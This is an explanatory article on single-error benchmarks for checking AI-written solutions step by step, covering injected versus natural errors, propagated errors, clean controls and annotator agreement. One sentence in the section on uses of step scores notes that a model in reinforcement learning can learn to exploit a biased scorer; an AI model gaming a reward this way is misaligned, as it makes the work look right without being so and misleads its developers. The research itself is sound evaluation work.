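# Benchmarks that inject one error per solution: why they are used and what their detection rates show

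## Step-level error detection and where flawed solutions come from

Step-level error detection is the task of reading a worked solution one step at a time and finding where, if anywhere, it goes wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write far more solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming than people could read, so developers leave much of the checking to other models. A common way to test how well a model checks solutions is to plant one mistake in a correct solution and see whether the model finds it. A test set in which every flawed solution contains exactly one planted mistake is called a *single-error benchmark*.

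### Why anyone checks the steps

Comparing a solution's final answer with an answer key is the easiest way to grade it, but this misses wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with definite answers, and had mathematics graduate students check the reasoning. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the students accepted the reasoning in only 39.7% of cases, so about half of the right answers lacked sound reasoning. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models reached 13 right answers, and the students rejected the reasoning for all 13. Under the study's strict standard, a solution was unsound if it spotted a pattern in a few examples and guessed the rest.

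The size of the gap depends on the problems and on what counts as an error. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the share of right-answer solutions containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. That rate is lower than the olympiad figure, but the studies differ too much in subject and standards to show a trend.

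Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether an answer key helps a model check reasoning. Eight models judged the solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. With the answer, the models flagged about 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions, but they did no better on solutions that had a right answer and a false step. Most of the apparent improvement came from comparing final answers.

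Proofs, and most of what research mathematicians write, have no final answer to compare. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved problems, and withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so a person or a model has to read the steps to find such errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) is one recent attempt to train models to do this for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

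Developers also check steps so that they can use the scores to choose among solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper from OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and multiplied those probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution whose three steps score 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95 gets 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.95, or about 0.28, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. They then had a second model write many solutions to the same problem and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, this picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right. The two models had different training data, but the step-level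 model also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list two further uses for step scores. One is to guide a search, in which a model drafts several versions of the next step and continues from the highest-scoring one. The other is to serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Results for this second use are weaker. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, note that step rewards have brought only limited improvement over rewards for the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the scorer is itself a trained model with its own biases, which a model in training can learn to exploit. For both uses, it matters how often step scores miss an error.

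### Solutions, steps and verifiers

A *solution* is an ordered list of steps, s₁ to sₙ, that ends in an answer or, for a proof, in the statement to be proved. Guo and colleagues give the usual definition of correctness, in which a *step* is correct if it follows from the problem and the steps before it, and a solution is correct only if all its steps are. The boundaries between steps are a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, while Guo and colleagues merge any fragment shorter than twelve tokens (words or pieces of words) with its neighbour. The choice matters because the wrong step is easier to identify among four long steps than among twenty short ones.

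A *verifier* is a model or program that reads a finished solution and judges whether it, or each of its steps, is correct. A general-purpose chatbot can act as a verifier if asked to critique a solution. A *process reward model* is a verifier trained to score each step, typically with a number between 0 and 1. Researchers set a cutoff and treat the first step that scores below it as the point where the solution fails.

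The meaning of such a score depends on how the steps were labelled. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or unclear. In a cheaper method, Monte Carlo labelling, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that current models often notice and repair their own mistakes, so a wrong step can be labelled good. When they labelled the same 1,000 solutions using two different models to finish them, the labels matched on only 79% of steps. A process reward model trained on such labels estimates whether a solution can still reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

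### Three tasks

"Finding the error" can mean three different tasks for a verifier. It may only have to say that a solution is flawed, it may have to name the step where the flaw enters, or it may also have to name the kind of error from a list such as calculation error, circular reasoning or unsupported guess. A verifier's *detection rate* is the share of flawed solutions it flags, regardless of where it places the error. Its *localisation rate* is the share of flawed solutions for which it names the right step. This can be much lower, since a verifier can flag a flawed solution while objecting to a correct step.

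Even experts find it harder to locate the first error in a solution than to tell whether the solution contains one. In a pilot study for their physics work, Yeadon and colleagues asked six annotators to mark the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. Labels for the kind of error worked poorly, with three quarters of the judgements falling into just two categories, so the researchers dropped them from the main study. A benchmark that scores a verifier on finding the exact step therefore needs a reliable source for where the first error is.

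### Natural and injected errors

Flawed solutions for such tests come from two sources. A *natural error* is a mistake that a model or person made while trying to solve the problem, so someone has to find and label it. An *injected error* is a mistake that the test's makers planted in a correct solution, so they already know where it is.

Labelling natural errors takes a lot of expert time. Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours of human labour on labels for 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Injecting errors takes less work. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) produced most of the 6,216 test items in *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o alter correct solutions, and they checked a tenth of the items by hand. But injected errors may be less realistic, since they need not resemble the mistakes that models make unprompted.

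### Six shirts at half price

To illustrate the remaining terms, we add one step to a problem used in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Someone buys six shirts that normally cost $20 each, gets them at half price, and pays with $100. How much change is due? The correct solution takes three steps, and the second gives 60. We can inject an error by changing that result to 50 and computing step 3 from it.

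| Step | Correct solution | Solution with one injected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sale price of a shirt | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| 2. Cost of six shirts | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 6 = **50** |
| 3. Change from $100 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − **50** = **50** |

Step 2 in the right-hand column is the *root error*, the step where the mistake enters. Step 3 is a *propagated error*, which is false only because it builds on step 2. The subtraction in step 3 is correct, so a reader who saw only that line would find no mistake, but the buyer's change is still wrong.

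Researchers treat lines like step 3 in different ways. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call step 2 a "native error" and step 3 an "accumulation error". They separate the two by linking each step to its premises, the earlier steps it depends on. A step that is valid in itself but has a false premise is an accumulation error. A step that comes after the mistake but doesn't depend on it is not an accumulation error. For example, if the solution went on to remark that the buyer saved $10 on each shirt, that line would depend only on step 1 and would be true.

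Pandit and colleagues mark every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, similarly marks steps that extend a false conclusion as wrong and, where possible, assigns them the same type as the original error. Step 3 would then count as a calculation error even though its calculation is right. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) cuts each solution off after its first wrong step, which would remove step 3. Yang and colleagues add a rule that a later step counts as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts again with a sound approach.

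Under these conventions, the same three lines contain two wrong steps on a strict reading, or one if counting stops at the first. A single-error benchmark has one root error per solution. The OpenAI manuscripts had the same structure on a larger scale, where one wrong sign invalidated the paper it appeared in and two others.

The solution in the left-hand column can also serve as a *clean control*, a correct solution that test makers show the verifier unaltered to measure false alarms. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean controls that the verifier wrongly flags. Clean controls are needed because a program that called every solution flawed would have a perfect detection rate.

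Suppose a developer plants one error in each of 100 correct solutions, a verifier flags 80 of them, and the developer announces that it catches 80% of errors. Because there are as many errors as flawed solutions, the count of flagged solutions is easily mistaken for a count of errors found. A student's homework or a model's attempt at a hard problem may contain one mistake or five, none of them planted. It is unclear what the 80% figure means for such work, since it was measured only on solutions with exactly one error.

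## How a solution with exactly one error is made and checked

To make a flawed test item, a benchmark's makers take a solution they believe to be correct, choose a step and a kind of error, and alter the step. They then decide how to handle the later steps, which still fit the original. Finally, they check the item and keep the unaltered solution as a clean control. All of these choices affect how easy the error is to find, but how they handle the later steps probably matters most.

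### Starting from a correct solution

Some researchers use software to check every step of the original solution. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build solutions to logic puzzles from rule templates and confirm each step with a symbolic prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) start with proofs of competition problems written in Lean, a language that lets a program check a whole proof, and use only proofs that pass.

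*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether models can find numerical errors in the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies. Panda made a similar check on these accounts, confirming that assets equalled liabilities plus equity in each set, and dropped companies whose published figures were inconsistent.

Other benchmark makers rely on correct final answers when they select problems. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, such as plain step-by-step reasoning or a plan followed by its execution. They kept 27 problems on which all six solutions reached the right answer. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose easy image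 questions that several models consistently answered correctly.

A correct final answer is weaker evidence than a checked proof that the original solution has no errors, because some steps may still be wrong, especially on hard problems. If the benchmark's makers overlook one wrong step, the altered solution has two errors and the supposedly clean control has one. This is a good reason to plant errors in solutions to easy problems, or in solutions that software can check.

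### Making the edit

Chi and Wang use the logical rule applied at each step to determine which errors they can inject there, because a step without units, for example, can't contain a unit-conversion mistake. One of their puzzles ends with a rule that exactly one of two statements is true. The first statement is false, so the second must be true. In the flawed version, the last step treats the rule as if the statements were either both true or both false, and concludes that the second is also false.

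Makers can alter the step by a fixed rule or ask a language model to do it. Panda uses a rule. The kind of error determines which figure to change, and a short program replaces the original value v with

v′ = v + s × |v| × m/100,

where m is one of six sizes from 0.5% to 20%, and s is +1 or −1 at random. The maker therefore knows exactly which figure changed and by how much, and can test whether larger errors are easier to find.

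Such mechanical edits can leave traces. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise reports whole millions. On a sample with 62 errors, Claude Sonnet 4 found all of them, citing the odd decimals in some of its explanations. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the statement, the model found 49 (79%). It raised no false alarms in either condition. Qwen 3 235B's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. The decimals inflated some models' scores but not others, so they could also have distorted a ranking.

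A language model can make more varied edits, and it can alter text for which nobody has written a rule. Ulusan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change one small thing in a correct Lean proof, such as swapping two assumptions with similar names. They preferred a model to rules because many possible changes only produce trivial syntax errors, and picking one that alters the meaning takes some understanding of the proof. (Their benchmark also contains four other kinds of flawed proof, which do not come from a single change to a correct one.)

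Having a language model insert the error gives the maker less control over what changes. Chen and colleagues told a model to introduce only a small error into an explanation of why a picture showed a mitochondrion, a structure inside cells. The model made several changes. It described the outer membrane as slightly folded inward and the inner folds as parallel and unbranched, and it added that chloroplasts have three membranes. The last change is arguably harmless, since a chloroplast has a double membrane around it and more membranes inside. The new version is also wordier, with remarks about what one sometimes sees "under specific conditions", so a judge could prefer the original for its style without noticing any mistake.

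Chen and colleagues' instructions allow one or two errors per solution for slips such as misspellings and swapped digits. Each flawed solution in their benchmark therefore has one kind of error, but may have two errors of that kind.

A benchmark can also combine rules with language models. Chi and Wang inject the error in symbols, then have the correct and flawed versions translated into ordinary prose with the same names, background story and wording for each fact. This makes a verifier less likely to recognise the flawed version by its style.

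### What happens to the later steps

Suppose we want to plant an error in step 2 of the shirt problem, where six shirts at $10 each cost $60 and the buyer pays with $100. We can leave step 3 as it was, recompute it from the wrong result, or choose an edit that keeps the final answer correct.

| | Later step left unchanged | Later step recomputed | Edit that keeps the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
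| 1. Sale price | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| 2. Cost of six shirts | 10 × 6 = **50** | 10 × 6 = **50** | 10 **+** 6 = 60 |
| 3. Change from $100 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − **50** = **50** | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Root errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False steps | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clue outside step 2 | Step 3 contradicts step 2 | The final answer is wrong | None |

**Leaving the later steps unchanged** takes the least work and gives a verifier two chances to notice the error. A verifier that fails to check 10 × 6 may still see that step 3 subtracts 60 when the shirts supposedly cost 50.

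However, the contradiction does not show which step is wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between testing whether a step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and testing whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. When a step passes the first test and fails the second, the fault may lie in that step, in the next one, or in a detail that the division into steps hides. Many verifiers apply only the first test, reading forward and marking the first step they reject as the error. If such a verifier misses the false multiplication in step 2, it will reject step 3 instead, so it detects the error but does not localise it.

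In this version the answer is still $40, so a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers would not detect the error. Altering step 3 instead would have changed the answer.

Even the number of errors is open to dispute. In the labelling scheme of Mukherjee and colleagues, a step that uses the wrong value for an earlier result contains its own logical inconsistency, so step 3 arguably counts as a second error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead requires a correct step to be consistent with the problem and with all previous *correct* steps. Step 3 meets this requirement because 60 is the true cost of the shirts.

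In company accounts, injecting an error only makes sense if the other figures are left unchanged. Panda defines an error as a broken relation between figures, for example when one statement gives net income as 101,832 and another gives 103,868.64, which is 2% more. If Panda had raised every linked figure to match, the accounts would have been consistent and there would have been no error to find. A wrong multiplication is different, because 10 × 6 = 50 is false whatever the other lines contain. A mismatch in the accounts also does not show by itself which figure is wrong. Panda ran a simple program that checked 15 accounting relations, and the program correctly identified the faulty figure for only 62.6% of the errors it detected.

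**Recomputing the later steps** removes the contradiction. Chi and Wang do this systematically. They keep everything before the altered step identical, and their prover works out all the later steps as though the wrong conclusion were true. In the shirt problem, step 3 becomes 100 − 50 = 50, which follows correctly from step 2. A verifier that checks each step against the ones before it can therefore catch the mistake only at the altered step.

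But recomputing makes the final answer wrong, so a verifier that can solve the problem may flag the solution without examining its steps, much as the models in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment did when they were given the correct answer. This can make an error easier to detect but harder to localise, especially on problems that are easy for the verifier.

A single root error also produces several false steps. Chi and Wang label the altered step and everything after it as wrong, so an error in the third of eight steps produces six wrong labels. They tested models on 100 flawed solutions of seven to ten steps each. Gemini 3.1 labelled 94.1% of the steps correctly but identified the first wrong step in 82.5% of solutions, and for GPT-5 the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Part of such a gap arises because a verifier that notices the error one step late in an eight-step solution still labels seven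 of the eight steps correctly, but gets no credit for finding the first error.

Recomputing does not always produce a false statement. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the flawed solution skips a step that establishes a needed fact, but every conclusion it reaches, including the final one, also appears in the correct solution. The labels still mark the last three steps as wrong because the first of them uses a fact that the solution has not yet established. Pandit and colleagues met the same difficulty with natural errors. When a solution overlooks a case, there is no line to mark for the omission, so their annotators mark the step with the incomplete result.

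**Keeping the final answer right** prevents a verifier from succeeding by checking the answer alone. Chen and colleagues made 738 pairs of solutions, each with an original and an altered version that reaches the same correct answer. In the shirt problem, we could write 10 + 6 = 60 in step 2. The operation is wrong but the result is right, so step 3 still follows and a verifier can find the error only by checking step 2.

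Such edits are hard to make in a longer solution, since a mistake that matters usually changes the result. If step 2 wrongly gives 50 and step 3 then claims that 100 − 50 = 40, the final answer is right but the solution has two root errors. An edit can also leave a contradiction behind. One of Chen and colleagues' questions shows a family tree and asks how a disease is inherited. The altered solution describes an affected daughter as a son, an error that a judge should need the picture to find. But the rest of the text still calls the same person female, so a judge could find the mistake without seeing the picture.

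The models in that study also saw both versions together and only had to pick the better one. Most of the text was the same in both, which should make the altered words easier to spot. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the original in 92% to 99% of pairs, depending on the kind of error. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 41% to 58%, about the same as guessing. These figures are not detection rates, because in ordinary use a verifier has no clean copy to compare with.

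"Exactly one error" can therefore mean one root error, as in the recomputed version, or one false step, as in the version that keeps the answer right. The two meanings coincide when no later step depends on the altered one, such as when the error is in the last step. Otherwise, comparing scores from two benchmarks requires knowing whether the steps after the error were recomputed in each.

### Checking the flawed items

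After editing a solution, the benchmark's makers need to confirm that the edit introduced exactly one real error and that the verifier could find it from the text.

Panda compared each altered set of accounts with its original and confirmed that exactly one figure had changed, by the intended amount. All 1,942 flawed items passed, but 119 were unusable because the altered figure did not appear in the statement given to the models. Panda relabelled these items as "not enough information" and excluded them from the scores. If they had stayed in, a verifier that found every visible error and never guessed would have scored 1,823 out of 1,942, or 93.9%.

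Even an error that appears on the page may be impossible to establish, because the reader needs other figures to check it against and Panda's simplified statements leave out many lines. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 13 of the 62 errors after rounding. A careful accountant might have caught some of these, but others may have been impossible for anyone to detect from the same figures.

A formal check can show whether an edit was harmless, which can't be determined by comparing the two versions. For most kinds of item, Chi and Wang discard the item if the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. Ulusan and colleagues discard an altered proof if Lean accepts it, or if it fails for a trivial reason such as a stray symbol. They also read 50 of their 250 pairs themselves. None of these checks counts the errors, though, since Lean rejects a proof whether it has one mistake or five.

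The result also depends on what the makers count as an error. In about 6% of Chi and Wang's 20,000 training items, the "error" is a valid step repeated from earlier in the solution, which they count as wrong because it makes no progress. These solutions contain no error by the usual definition of a correct step.

Checking by hand is slower but can cover all three questions. Lim and colleagues manually verified that each of their 42 flawed solutions contained exactly one intended error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. This was feasible because the set was small, drawn from nine problems, most of them in all six formats.

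They then showed 50 people a mixture of altered and unaltered solutions. In every format, readers flagged between 92% and 96% of the flawed solutions, counting "I cannot determine" as a flag. Among readers who named a step, 95.5% correctly located the error in plain step-by-step solutions, compared with 52.2% in solutions built from a general template. Each of these percentages is based on fewer than 30 judgements, so small differences between formats mean little, but the gap in locating errors is large.

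The kind of error was less clear to readers than its location. Across all formats, readers who found the right step chose the intended kind of error in only 43 of 109 cases. Yeadon and colleagues had similar trouble with natural errors. Hand-checking can make the person who inserted an error confident about where it is, but it doesn't ensure that other people would describe the error the same way.

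### Keeping the original as a control

Including the unaltered solution takes no extra work, and without it a high detection rate is hard to interpret. In Panda's test, seven of fourteen models flagged every flawed set of accounts, but they also flagged all 43 clean ones. Two more flagged 41 of the 43 clean sets. These nine models did not show that they could tell flawed accounts from correct ones, whatever their detection rates.

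A correct solution can also be a poor control if it doesn't contain enough information for a reader to see that it is correct. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the statement gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. The addition was right, but the simplified statement had left out the lines containing the remaining assets. Panda's instructions probably contributed, since they listed sums for the models to check without explaining that some lines might be missing.

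Benchmark makers also need enough clean solutions as controls. Panda's full set has 43 clean items out of 1,985, so a program that called everything flawed would be right 97.8% of the time. For the main comparison, Panda used a smaller sample with 43 clean and 62 flawed items. Lim and colleagues rotated the errors among their readers, so some people saw a format with an error and others saw it without one. The readers wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean solutions in the plain step-by-step format and 20.8% in a format that splits the problem into smaller questions.

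### How invalid items limit the score

Suppose that 7.5% of the supposedly flawed solutions contain no real error, because the edits were harmless. A perfect verifier will flag the other 92.5% and correctly pass these, so its measured detection rate is 92.5%. More generally, if a share x of the items is invalid, then

measured detection rate = (1 − x) × d + x × f,

where d is the share of real errors the verifier detects and f is the share of error-free items it flags. With x at 7.5%, a verifier that detects 80% of real errors and flags 10% of correct solutions will score 0.925 × 0.80 + 0.075 × 0.10, or about 74.8%.

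A verifier can score above 92.5% on such a set only by flagging items that contain no error, so near the top of the scale a higher score may come from a worse verifier. To reach 97%, it would have to flag at least 60% of those items, even if it caught every real error.

The 7.5% comes from Li and colleagues, whose evaluators judged that 92.5% of 180 sampled items met the instructions for making them. An item that didn't meet them could still contain an error, such as one of the wrong kind. The limit for that benchmark is therefore between 92.5% and 100%, and finding it would require a separate count of the items with no error.

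Mistakes in the clean controls distort the false-alarm rate in the same way. If 3.5% of the controls contain an error that their makers overlooked, a perfect verifier will flag those solutions, and its measured false-alarm rate will be 3.5%. If such an error also remains in the altered copy, a verifier that reports it has found a real mistake, but the benchmark will score the verifier as having picked the wrong step.

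## Known labels: what injection offers over annotating natural errors

The strongest reason for injecting errors is that benchmark makers know in advance which step contains the error and what kind of error it is. With a natural error, someone has to work out both afterwards, and experts often disagree.

### What the makers know

The record of a planted error can be very detailed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers, uses 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. Each error's record includes its location, original and altered text, type, severity, description and correct answer. These details were recorded when the errors were injected, without a separate annotation study.

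The label on a planted error also doesn't depend on any verifier's opinion, so it stays the same whichever models are later tested. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot unnecessary permissions given to AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions). For some of its data, however, a permission counted as unnecessary only if two models agreed that it was. Either of those models would have found every labelled case if tested on the same data, so the researchers had to test a third.

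An edit at a known location can still be harmless. Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in records of agents at work, for example by making a step rely on an outdated version of a file. They require a person to confirm that such a fault is real. Neither of their two injected sets had met that requirement, so they treat the results on both as diagnostics, not as evidence.

### Errors with no clear location

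Some natural errors have no exact location. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs can point to the false words in medical statements. They had a language model plant one error in each of 300 correct statements, for instance by swapping one medical term for another, and recorded the altered words. For comparison, they took 40 false statements from an existing dataset, treated them as natural errors, and had three language models mark the false words.

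The three models agreed closely, with an average overlap score of 0.87 out of 1, but a human expert who checked 18 of the marked passages accepted only one fully and another in part. Most of these statements reversed a study's whole conclusion. One claimed that the shin component of an artificial knee has no significant effect on alignment and that the design of the thigh component is decisive, the opposite of what the source found, and no single word in it is the mistake. The models' agreement was therefore weak evidence that their labels were right, and the researchers used only the planted errors to score location. They concede that these are "cleaner and more isolated" than many natural ones.

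The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues shows that solutions are still hard to label when their steps are numbered, even though numbering should make the task easier because the annotator only has to choose a number.

### Labelling 237 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 solutions to their 79 physics questions, none with planted errors. They defined the first error as the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. A false claim counts even if the solution later corrects it or never uses it. An omitted proof doesn't count, nor does an abandoned approach unless it contains a false claim.

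The annotation instructions ask for the first error rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, which would have required a second and less reliable judgement about cause. In their example, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution uses 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer, but the label goes on step 2 because that error comes first.

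In the pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time and chose steps at most one apart 64% of the time. When the annotators discussed their disagreements, they found that the most common cause was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries something out before settling on a method.

The main study used two independent sets of labels. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against those labels, and Claude replied. Claude then gave a final verdict after seeing labels that GPT-5.5 had produced on its own.

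| Question | Agreement between physicists and models |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? (where both named one) | 51.4% |

Choosing steps at random would have produced 15.1% agreement on the last question, so the agreement between the two sets of labels clearly reflects more than chance. But in almost half of these cases, the "right" step depended on who had labelled the solution. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, and made the final decision for 42 of the 237 solutions. These included 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, the most important group for the study.

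The researchers also judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. They corrected the answers they kept, but an unnoticed mistake could easily mislead an annotator. In one experiment, they gave seven models flawed solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer.

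The false answer even made models miss errors that they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a model located the exact first error when it had no answer to compare with, but in 98 of those cases it passed the solution as correct when given the false answer. Models that were told a wrong answer was correct also raised 199 new false alarms on error-free solutions, and in 165 of them the model blamed a step in the middle of the solution. These models were verifying solutions, but a model that labels errors using a faulty answer key would presumably run the same risk.

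Even when the first false step is labeled reliably, it may be unimportant. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, eight errors were in abandoned attempts or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these answered a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model correctly answered "down", but for the wrong reason, that the amplitude falls. A benchmark maker who plants errors can choose ones that the rest of the solution depends on.

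Yeadon and colleagues decided against injection, arguing that planting a flaw "changes the object of study". The main objection to injection is this doubt about whether planted errors resemble real ones. Better labels don't remove it, because a benchmark could mark the location of every error correctly even if its errors were unrealistic.

### Natural-error benchmarks also pick one target

Because labelling is so difficult, most benchmarks of natural errors ask for only one location per solution. The practice goes back at least to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They asked annotators for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. They used that one judgement to label the whole solution, marking every earlier step correct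 and every later one incorrect. They discarded about 20% of their data to remove ambiguous problems and the work of annotators who often disagreed with others.

Lightman and colleagues followed a similar rule in 2023 for most of PRM800K, the published version of their step labels, with labellers stopping at the first wrong step. One reason was to make a fair comparison with a model trained only on whether final answers were right. With either kind of training, the model learns from a correct solution that every step is fine, and from a flawed one that there is a mistake. The step labels add only where the first mistake is. Labelling later mistakes would have given the step-trained model an even larger information advantage.

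The other reason was that recording the position of the first mistake takes little extra work, since a person without an answer key has to read that far anyway to find out whether a solution is correct. To screen labellers, the researchers gave them 30 test questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In their own labels, the researchers allowed for ambiguity by marking the steps that a labeller could reasonably call wrong.

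Zheng and colleagues give a more basic reason for stopping at the first error in ProcessBench. It is debatable whether a step that follows validly from a mistake is itself correct. One solution in the benchmark is meant to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but leads to the answer 28° instead of the correct 152°. The label marks only the step with the sign error.

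ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from four existing collections. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see reference solutions. They did not label the type of error, because the researchers thought classifying errors was intractable. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% overall.

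| Source of problems | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark, so agreement on everything the annotators read must have been lower. Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes many errors that are hard to locate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the benchmark and that some labeled error locations may still be wrong, especially on olympiad problems.

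Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, select only failures that have a single main cause. Their benchmark contains 1,243 failed attempts by AI agents to answer questions by searching the web, with an average of 73 messages per attempt. Annotators marked the earliest decision that established the failure and that, if corrected, would have made the right answer attainable. They also chose one of six causes, such as relying on an unchecked source. They discarded attempts that had several independent errors of similar weight.

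The selected attempts may still contain lesser mistakes, so this is not strictly a single-error benchmark. But it shows that some benchmark builders who use natural errors also avoid solutions with several errors. When a benchmark allows only one correct location per item, an item with two equally good candidates is a problem whether its errors are natural or injected.

Only one annotator labelled each attempt, starting from regions that Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested. To allow for ambiguity, the annotator also marked a range of acceptable messages around the chosen one, averaging 4.3 messages. The best system tested, which used GPT-5.5, named the exact message in 44.9% of cases and a message within the range in 58.7%.

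People can sometimes agree well on where a natural failure begins. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in failed agent runs. On one set of runs, their agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On longer runs with more code, it was 0.67, excluding runs on which no two annotators agreed. Even on the first set, agreement about the category of error was only fair. Some material is thus much harder to label than other material, and researchers may not need to plant errors to get reliable locations when the task is short and the failure is clear.

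### Labelling every step

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent olympiad-level problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Mathematicians then labeled every step of 200 solutions, including the steps after the first error, and the labels went through three rounds of review. The work took 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step.

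The annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. This total includes propagated errors, so it is not a count of separate mistakes, and a different rule for labelling those errors would change it. *AudioProcessBench*, for instance, counts a step as correct if it merely restates the reasoning so far, even when that reasoning contains an error, such as a report of a barking dog that is not in the recording. Labelling only the first error takes less time than labelling every step and avoids the need to decide how to treat propagated errors.

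Correct solutions can also be scarce among unedited test items. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, only four had no wrong step. Injection avoids this shortage because every flawed item has a correct original.

Hard2Verify is much harder for some verifiers than ProcessBench. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, for example, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify at finding the first error. This score combines success on flawed and correct solutions. Both benchmarks use natural errors, so a difference between injected and natural errors can't explain the gap.

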